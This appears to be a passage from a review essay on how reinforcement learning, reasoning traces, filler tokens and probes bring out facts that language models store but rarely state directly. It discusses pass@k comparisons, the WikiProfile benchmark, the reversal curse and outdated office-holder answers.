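Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts a reply only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If one of the two correct replies in the earlier example had faulty reasoning, the value at *k* = 50 would fall from 0.75 to 0.50.

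By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues had a model with eight billion parameters check each reasoning trace several times, but even occasional mistakes can add up over 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. For GSM8K questions that the base model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. On AIME 2024, they found at least one for five of six questions. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain all of the base models' success, but these samples are too small to estimate how much such guesses contribute on hard problems.

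Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that longer training does find solutions that a base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training. The paper also reports that other problems stopped being solvable, and that these losses increasingly offset the gains.

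Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the original models really overtake the trained ones. Only one of nine public models met the statistical criterion. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for the number of tests. The result also depended on the limit on reply length. On the same problems, one original model never overtook its trained version with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but clearly did with a limit of 32,000. At the lower limit, the original model ran out of space in 30.6% of its replies, compared with 12.2% for the trained version.

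Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 replies per problem:

| Trained model | Lead at *k* = 1 | Lead at *k* = 128 | Clearly overtaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

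For ProRL-1.5B, the loss came from 33 problems that the original model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. On these, the trained model often repeated the same wrong answer. Judging from the figures, it also solved about 11 problems that the original model never did.

We can learn little about pretraining from these comparisons, because the original models had already learned from the reasoning traces of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Yang's controlled experiment avoids this problem by starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they still solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems. Only one of the four met the criterion for a clear crossover. A version trained on written solutions solved 24 more problems than the starting model.

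*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such losses. If each way of solving problems is the only one that works on some problems, making one way more likely must lower the success rate on others. But the losses needn't outweigh the gains. AceReason-7B failed on 14 problems that its original model had solved, yet still scored higher overall at *k* = 128.

The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while adding some and losing others. Evaluators who want to measure what pretraining provided should test the base model directly, check the reasoning behind rare correct answers, and give the model enough tokens to finish. To compare it with a trained version, they should use extra computation to add problems before adding samples per problem. In one of Yang's simulations, 4,000 problems with 128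 replies each gave an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, while 1,000 problems with 512 replies each gave only 49%.

Studies of how models combine skills also suggest that earlier training matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' individual mathematical skills, but the models still usually failed problems that required two of them together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems through reinforcement learning only if their earlier training had included two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the models could already solve the individual parts.

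## Reasoning before recalling a single fact

Writing out a calculation helps a model because later steps can build on earlier results. A question such as who wrote a certain book has no steps to write out, yet many models answer such questions better when they reason first. Reasoning and further training can both bring out facts that a model rarely gives when it answers directly.

### Switching reasoning on and off

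*Thinking to Recall* tested three models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so any difference in accuracy must come from how it uses its stored knowledge. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates. The EntityQuestions sample covered a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. These relations have many possible answers, so guesses are rarely right.

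Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, for all three models on both sets. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and pass@k nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. If reasoning had only helped with answers that were already fairly likely, extra attempts without reasoning should have closed the gap.

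The researchers summarised each comparison as a weighted average of the relative gains:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\frac{r_k}{d_k} - 1\right)$$

Here *r*ₖ is pass@k with reasoning, *d*ₖ is pass@k without it, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights from 1 to 100. About three-quarters of the weight falls on values of *k* above 50, so Ω mostly reflects performance over many attempts. Weaker models gained more from reasoning by this measure, partly because it counts a rise from 10% to 20% as a gain of 100% but a rise from 50% to 60% as a gain of only 20%.

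Some questions might contain hidden steps that reasoning helps to separate. SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that need reasoning or several steps, and about 90% of the set needs only one step. The researchers found no sign that the labelled questions gained more from reasoning than the rest, but so few questions were labelled that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, made a similar comparison with one answer to each of 800 SimpleQA questions. The last two columns are calculated from their figures:

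| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Correct among attempted, off | Correct among attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 answered more questions, and a larger share of its answers were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more correct answers with reasoning, mainly because it attempted 70% of the questions instead of 42%. It was instructed to answer only when sure, so its higher accuracy is weak evidence that reasoning improved its recall. Reasoning did not raise Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy, perhaps because the model stores few of these facts.

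### Filler in place of reasoning

The "Let me think." test in *Thinking to Recall* replaced the reasoning trace with filler of the same length but no useful content, to measure the effect of extra computation alone. In this test, with one attempt per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

The model might work better in reasoning mode whatever the trace contains, for instance because its training included more examples in that mode. To test this, the researchers also tried a trace with a single "Let me think." It helped less than the long filler, so the length of the filler matters.

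One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although in the trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the short one.

On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the range of *k*, but with one attempt, real traces gave only 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions. Filler therefore seems to provide most of the gain in a single answer, and the trace's content probably matters more for answers that take many attempts to find.

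Other experiments show that models can use filler without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) inserted spaces, full stops and other characters before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. This raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by up to 12.4 percentage points. Larger models gained less, and with more than 1,024 filler tokens accuracy almost always fell to 20–30%, close to chance. The test compared letter probabilities, so the extra computation may have helped the small model match answers to letters as well as recall facts.

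In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. They could read the recalled number from the model's internal activations at the filler positions. When they copied those activations from one question to another, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

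These questions also require a sum, so the gain doesn't come only from better recall. When DeepSeek V3 failed on questions with two facts, its activations typically contained both facts but not their sum, so the model usually had trouble combining the facts rather than finding them.

### Related facts as a way to the answer

Psychologists have long proposed that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. *Thinking to Recall* tested whether facts in a trace help a model in a similar way, which it calls factual priming:

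1. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the concrete facts in each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces.
2. A model removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that linked the correct answer to the question, and did the same for the answer that Flash had actually given.
4. Flash received the question and the remaining facts, with reasoning off.

For comparison, Flash also received a meaningless text of the same length. The facts raised pass@k far more than this text and recovered most of the gain from reasoning. They worked even better when the researchers turned reasoning on and replaced the reasoning trace with them. On EntityQuestions, this replacement matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

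When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the facts from that list without the statement about the tenth king, and the model still named Birendra. When they supplied meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

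The list may help by turning a question about the tenth king into one about who came next. With the list written out, the model also doesn't have to count internally. The result is still evidence of stored knowledge, because the model produced the list itself.

The filter could have left in facts that mentioned the answer in another context. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the gain was smaller but still well above the gain from meaningless text.

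In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such linking facts for questions that require combining several facts. A second model, whose parameters stayed fixed, then answered with those facts in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.3% accuracy on three benchmarks with this method, compared with 24.4% when it answered directly. Both models also saw up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer, so this wasn't a closed-book test. The training may have taught the first model some new facts.

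### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls related facts can also get them wrong. *Thinking to Recall* checked the facts in all 100 traces for each question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. They then left out traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't judge, and compared the rest:

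| Facts in the trace | Correct answers, SimpleQA Verified | Correct answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

These differences overstate the harm from false facts, because a model is likely to both recall more false facts and give more wrong answers on a hard question. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained a false fact and ten that contained only correct facts. They plotted each question's success rate with a false fact against its rate with only correct facts. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the gap seems to remain after controlling for difficulty, though it is much smaller.

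Even this may overstate the effect, because random error in the rates on the horizontal axis also flattens a fitted line. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each rate for correct traces is estimated from ten traces. The expected slope is then 0.83 even if false facts do no harm. With 50 traces per estimate, it is 0.96. Taking the difference between the two rates for each question, then averaging across questions, would avoid this problem.

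The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A false fact may lead the model to a wrong answer, but a model already likely to give a wrong answer may also generate false facts that support it.

A model that states something false in its reasoning may still know the correct fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that models commonly get facts wrong while reasoning but state them correctly when asked about them separately.

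The researchers behind *Thinking to Recall* also simulated choosing among traces:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Choosing traces that state any facts produced at least half of the gain, and this needs no fact-checking. The score in the last row was obtained by checking the facts with web search, so it shows what better reasoning might achieve and isn't a closed-book score.

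Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and found that longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its results barely changed. With longer reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details.

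There is also a theoretical limit. If *A* is the correct answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final reply, then

$$I(A; R) \le I(A; M)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can bring out information that the parameters contain, but it can't add any. The inequality doesn't show how close a model already is to this limit.

Training can reinforce a model's false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They collected false statements from reasoning traces that had ended in correct answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Later in training, the models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often. For false statements about questions outside the training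 set, the increase was only 0.17 points.

The effect was just as strong when the model retracted the statement later in the same trace. A wrong answer from a model trained this way may therefore come from its own earlier traces rather than from pretraining.

### How far default reasoning falls short

If reasoning improves recall, models may not yet reason in the way that helps recall most. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* compared three conditions: an empty reasoning trace, the model's usual reasoning, and its usual reasoning with "think step-by-step" added to the prompt. GPT-5-mini extracted one answer from each reply, and a program checked whether that answer contained a reference answer.

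| Model | TriviaQA: empty trace | TriviaQA: usual | TriviaQA: with the phrase | Natural Questions: empty trace | Natural Questions: usual | Natural Questions: with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
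| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8% | 91.5% | – | 57.0% | 58.1% |

The models' usual reasoning added 6.9 points on average, and the added phrase raised scores by another 0.8. The phrase slightly lowered the MATH scores of three models, so the researchers conclude that the models don't reason as well as they could about facts. But GPT-5.2 also gained 1.2 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, so for that model the benefit doesn't seem specific to recall.

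Training made a larger difference. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, using a reward based on its final answer and the answer's format. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces raised TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%.

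Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%. The reward gave full credit for an exact match and half credit for a longer answer that contained the reference, so much of the increase probably came from a change in how the model worded its answers.

The trained model's traces were slightly longer than the original model's, averaging 107 tokens versus 94 on TriviaQA, but they didn't look better reasoned. Often the correct answer appeared earlier. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

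### Better recall without reasoning

If a trained model can name Kipling immediately, the trace may not be necessary. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer with a single short name. A judge model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The researchers removed test questions about facts in the training set. These are the accuracies before and after training, including results on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects:

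| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Some of this gain may come from answers becoming easier to grade. When people checked 100 replies from before training, they found that the judge had wrongly rejected 11 of the 56 correct ones. After training, it wrongly rejected 5 of 64 correct replies. It accepted no wrong answers in either sample. Correcting for these rates would put Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions at about 37.5% before training and 50.3% after, a gain of 12.8 points instead of 16.2. This is a rough estimate because the samples are small.

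To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then looked at the questions from Natural Questions that the models had got wrong under greedy decoding. After training, the models correctly answered about 84% of these questions when the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of the 128 samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16, and only 6–13% when it had never appeared.

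After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. The trained models' lead had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts, which fits the view that such training mostly makes existing answers more likely. Models trained on one dataset usually improved on the others too, apart from SimpleQA, which suggests that they learned more than the common answers in a single dataset. Removing the subjects from the test questions would show how much of the improvement came from better guessing.

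The most useful training questions were the ones the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for the same number of questions that the model usually got right. Correct answers occasionally appeared during training, and the reward then made them more likely.

### Where the results agree and differ

In all of these experiments, a wrong first answer was poor evidence that the model lacked the fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found further support for this by giving models the first token of the correct answer. Most of the errors that this hint fixed were ones the models could also fix by reasoning.

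Neither training experiment helped much on SimpleQA, where the models rarely answered correctly before training. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, so this result doesn't show that the models lack the facts.

The gap between reasoning and direct answers remained at 100 attempts, while the gap between trained and untrained models had largely closed by 256. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and questions were different, and a gap at 100 attempts may close with more. For example, if an answer has a 0.1% chance per attempt without reasoning and a 3% chance with it, the chance of finding it within 100 attempts is about 10% without reasoning and 95% with it. Without reasoning, it takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

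The experiments also differ on how much the written reasoning matters. Related facts clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-OSS-20B improved without visibly better reasoning traces, and the models that Yang and colleagues trained wrote no traces. Reasoning and training may largely fix the same failures, by making a stored answer more likely to come first. Testing a model trained for direct recall with and without reasoning would help test this. If reasoning added little, the two methods would mostly be reaching the same facts.

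## Facts a model recognises but does not produce

Reasoning and candidate scoring can both uncover facts that a model doesn't give directly. Scoring can do so because the evaluator supplies the right answer and the model only has to rank it above wrong ones. Researchers have tried both kinds of test on the same facts, and models usually recognise more right answers than they write. It is less clear how much of the difference is stored knowledge and how much arises because recognition is easier.

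### Measuring recognition

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by how often a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Let *A* be the set of right answers to a question *q*, including different wordings, and *W* a set of plausible wrong ones. For any method that gives each answer a score *s*:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[s(q,a) > s(q,w)\right]$$

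The term in the sum is 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so *K* is the share of right-wrong pairs that the method ranks correctly. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages *K* over paraphrases of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation.

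*K* depends on the scoring method, and the researchers compared four. Two measure how likely the model is to write the answer, using the answer's probability given the question, either raw or normalised by the number of tokens.

The third method is P(True). The prompt contains the question, one proposed answer, and two options: the answer is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". The model may be judging an answer that it has never written itself.

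The fourth method uses a probe. The evaluator runs the question and a proposed answer through the model and records **h**, the list of activations at one layer. The probe turns this list into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(q,a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 training questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They left out questions the model had failed, because the probe might have learned from them to detect whether the model knew the answer rather than whether a given answer was right. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test set.

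The first three methods need only token probabilities. If the probe has a clearly higher *K* than any of them, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

### A bus that shares its name with an engine

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
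|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so *K* is 3/8. Dividing by length lowers *K* to 2/8, because "BMW Group" then scores just above "Volvo". With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so *K* is 5/8; the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its *K* is 1.

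*K* measures only the order of the answers. The probe's highest score was 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

### The gap across three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relations, such as a person's spouse, which were the same four as in the EntityQuestions sample in *Thinking to Recall*. For each question, the model wrote one answer with greedy decoding and 1,000 more by sampling, and a judge model compared each answer with the reference answer. For 64% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

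The probe had a higher *K* than the best of the other methods for every model and every type of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral.

P(True) was always the best of the three methods that use token probabilities. It did especially well for Llama, which is why that model's gap was small. Asking the model to check an answer can therefore reveal some of the knowledge that answer probabilities miss, without a probe.

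For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Such answers are of little use in practice. When the probe picked the best of the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the missing reference answers, which a user wouldn't have.

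### Encoded and recalled facts in WikiProfile

A probe requires access to the model's activations, but WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, uses only written replies. It has ten questions for each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions in an automated process that used web search to reject ambiguous ones.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model continues the article's text after the words "along with bassist". The other adds a question about the bassist's name to the same passage. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse the fact by asking for the band. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

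If *c* of a model's eight replies to a question are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade for that question is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Partly correct answers and refusals don't count. If *E* is the set of two encoding tasks and *Q* the set of four recall questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{recalled: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task, and as recalled (or "known", in the paper's term) only if it passes all four questions. The models did the encoding tasks without reasoning and answered the recall questions both with and without it. This gives five profiles:

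- **Encoding failure:** the model has not encoded the fact and can't recall it.
- **Recall failure:** the model has encoded the fact but can't recall it, even with reasoning.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model has encoded the fact but recalls it only with reasoning.
- **Direct recall:** the model has encoded the fact and recalls it without reasoning.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails both encoding tasks but recalls the fact with reasoning. It may have worked out the answer, or the tasks may have missed a stored fact.

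The table gives the share of facts with each profile for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
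| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts, but 26% of the total were encoded facts that it couldn't recall without reasoning. For GPT-5, the figure was 34%. Larger Gemma models had far fewer encoding failures but more recall failures, because they couldn't recall many of the additional facts they encoded.

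Rare facts show the same difference between storage and recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning.

The definitions create part of the gap. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. It would appear to have a large recall problem even though every test was equally easy for it.

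In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so this example exaggerates the effect. A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions, because the encoding tasks and the two direct questions have the same answer. Without the passage, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and failed at least one for the other 17% or so, which is still a substantial loss.

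### Questions that reverse a fact

A model that can name the bassist of Love and Money may be unable to name the band that Bobby Paterson helped to form. Calderon and colleagues attribute the finding of this "reversal curse" to a 2024 study by Berglund and colleagues, which showed that models trained on "A is B" statements often fail when given B and asked for A.

In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts when the question reversed them. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of encoded facts, about 9 points lower than on the direct questions. With reasoning, the difference shrank to about 2 points.

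It largely disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. For nine models the reversed questions were easier than the direct ones, and for the other four they were about equally hard. Random guessing can't explain this, because a model that guesses among four options has about a 3% chance of getting more than half of its eight replies right. The researchers also put the right option in each position twice, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 25% and fail.

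Calderon and colleagues conclude that models link the two halves of the fact in both directions and fail only at recalling the answer. The multiple-choice results don't quite establish this, because a model can use the direct link to test each option. To find Bobby Paterson's band among four names, it can check whether Paterson was the bassist of each one. A model that stores only the link from band to bassist could pass this test and still fail when it has to produce the band's name itself.

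The options can also help in other ways. The question about Paterson's band mentions former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options, so a careful reader can rule it out without knowing anything about the band. The multiple-choice results still show that failing a reverse question isn't good evidence that the model lacks the fact altogether.

### Outdated answers

A model's training text may contain both an old fact and the newer one that replaced it. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They compared the log-likelihood per token that four base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, assigned to the old and new names.

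They looked for conflicts, where the old name scored higher after a plain question ("Who is ...?") but the new name scored higher after a dated one ("As of ..., who was ...?"). They counted only records where the new name's average log-probability after the dated question was at least −3 per token, or a typical token probability of about 5%. Between 4% and 10% of these records were conflicts.

The researchers then put a short date, such as "In 2022:", before the plain question. The new name now scored higher in 61–81% of the conflicts. They take this as evidence that the models knew the newer fact but preferred the older one. Free answers gave a very different picture:

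| Model | New name scores higher with the date | New name in free answers with the date | New name in free answers without the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 15% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 1% | 5% |

The first column covers all the conflicts, and the other two cover a test subset of 32 to 87 conflicts per model. The date clearly increased the number of correct free answers only for Mistral. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the apparent fall from 21% to 15% amounts to about two answers.

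Neither measure is a good estimate of what the models know. The candidate scores are high partly because Hossain and colleagues selected the conflicts using a very similar date cue, so the 61–81% mostly shows that two ways of giving the date tend to have the same effect. An instruction to answer with the most current fact changed the preferred name in only 15–42% of the same conflicts.

Some of the conflicts may also be near ties that any change to the prompt could reverse. The reported rates for all records imply that the dated question changed Llama's preference from the old name to the new one in 7.3% of cases, and from the new to the old in about 2.8%. For the smallest model, the figures were 2.4% and about 1.9%, so nearly as many changes went the wrong way. Altering the models' activations in a random direction made the new name score higher in 18–31% of the conflicts.

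The free answers probably understate what the models know, because base models often continued the question without naming anyone, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." When the question included the date, 79% of Llama's replies named no one. Adding solved examples to the prompt or using an instruction-tuned model would give a better comparison.

### What the right answer gives away

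Supplying the right answer gives the model information that a free-answer test doesn't. A model that has learned nothing about a Japanese politician's marriage may still rank a Japanese name above several European ones. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by taking wrong candidates from the model's own answers, which are usually plausible. Even so, a *K* of 0.7 or 0.8 may come from partial knowledge that would never be enough to produce the answer.

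Sok and colleagues gave models a milder form of help, the first token of the correct answer. They tested this hint on 16 instruction-tuned models and excluded one-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions, while a random first token lowered accuracy. But a hint can lead to the right answer even when the fact isn't stored, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris.

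To separate recognition from this kind of guessing, the researchers gave four models right and wrong first tokens for the same question. They used questions where the right first token wasn't among those the model was likely to produce, and paired questions with the same type of answer so that the right token for one was the wrong token for the other. They then looked at pairs of first tokens to which the model had given about the same probability.

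Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer in 74% of cases after the right starting token and in 78% after the wrong one, so a change of answer does not show that the model recognised the right token. Confidence was a better sign of recognition, because the models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected if they had no relevant knowledge.

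If a model recognises the right start for a share *r* of the questions and is equally likely to favour either start for the rest, then

$$0.60 \le r + \frac{1-r}{2} \le 0.67$$

This puts *r* between about 20% and 33%. This rough estimate suggests that models recognise a good number of the answer starts they would hardly ever produce, but well under half.

Models rarely find the right start to an answer on their own. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters for each answer and kept the completion it scored highest. The completion with the right start usually scored higher than most of the alternatives but lower than the wrong answer the model had originally preferred.

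The passages in WikiProfile may also contain clues to the answers. They are typically about 100 words long, and a passage about a Scottish band could help a model guess a name. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of them, so the passages don't simply state the answers. But a stronger model can make better use of the same clues.

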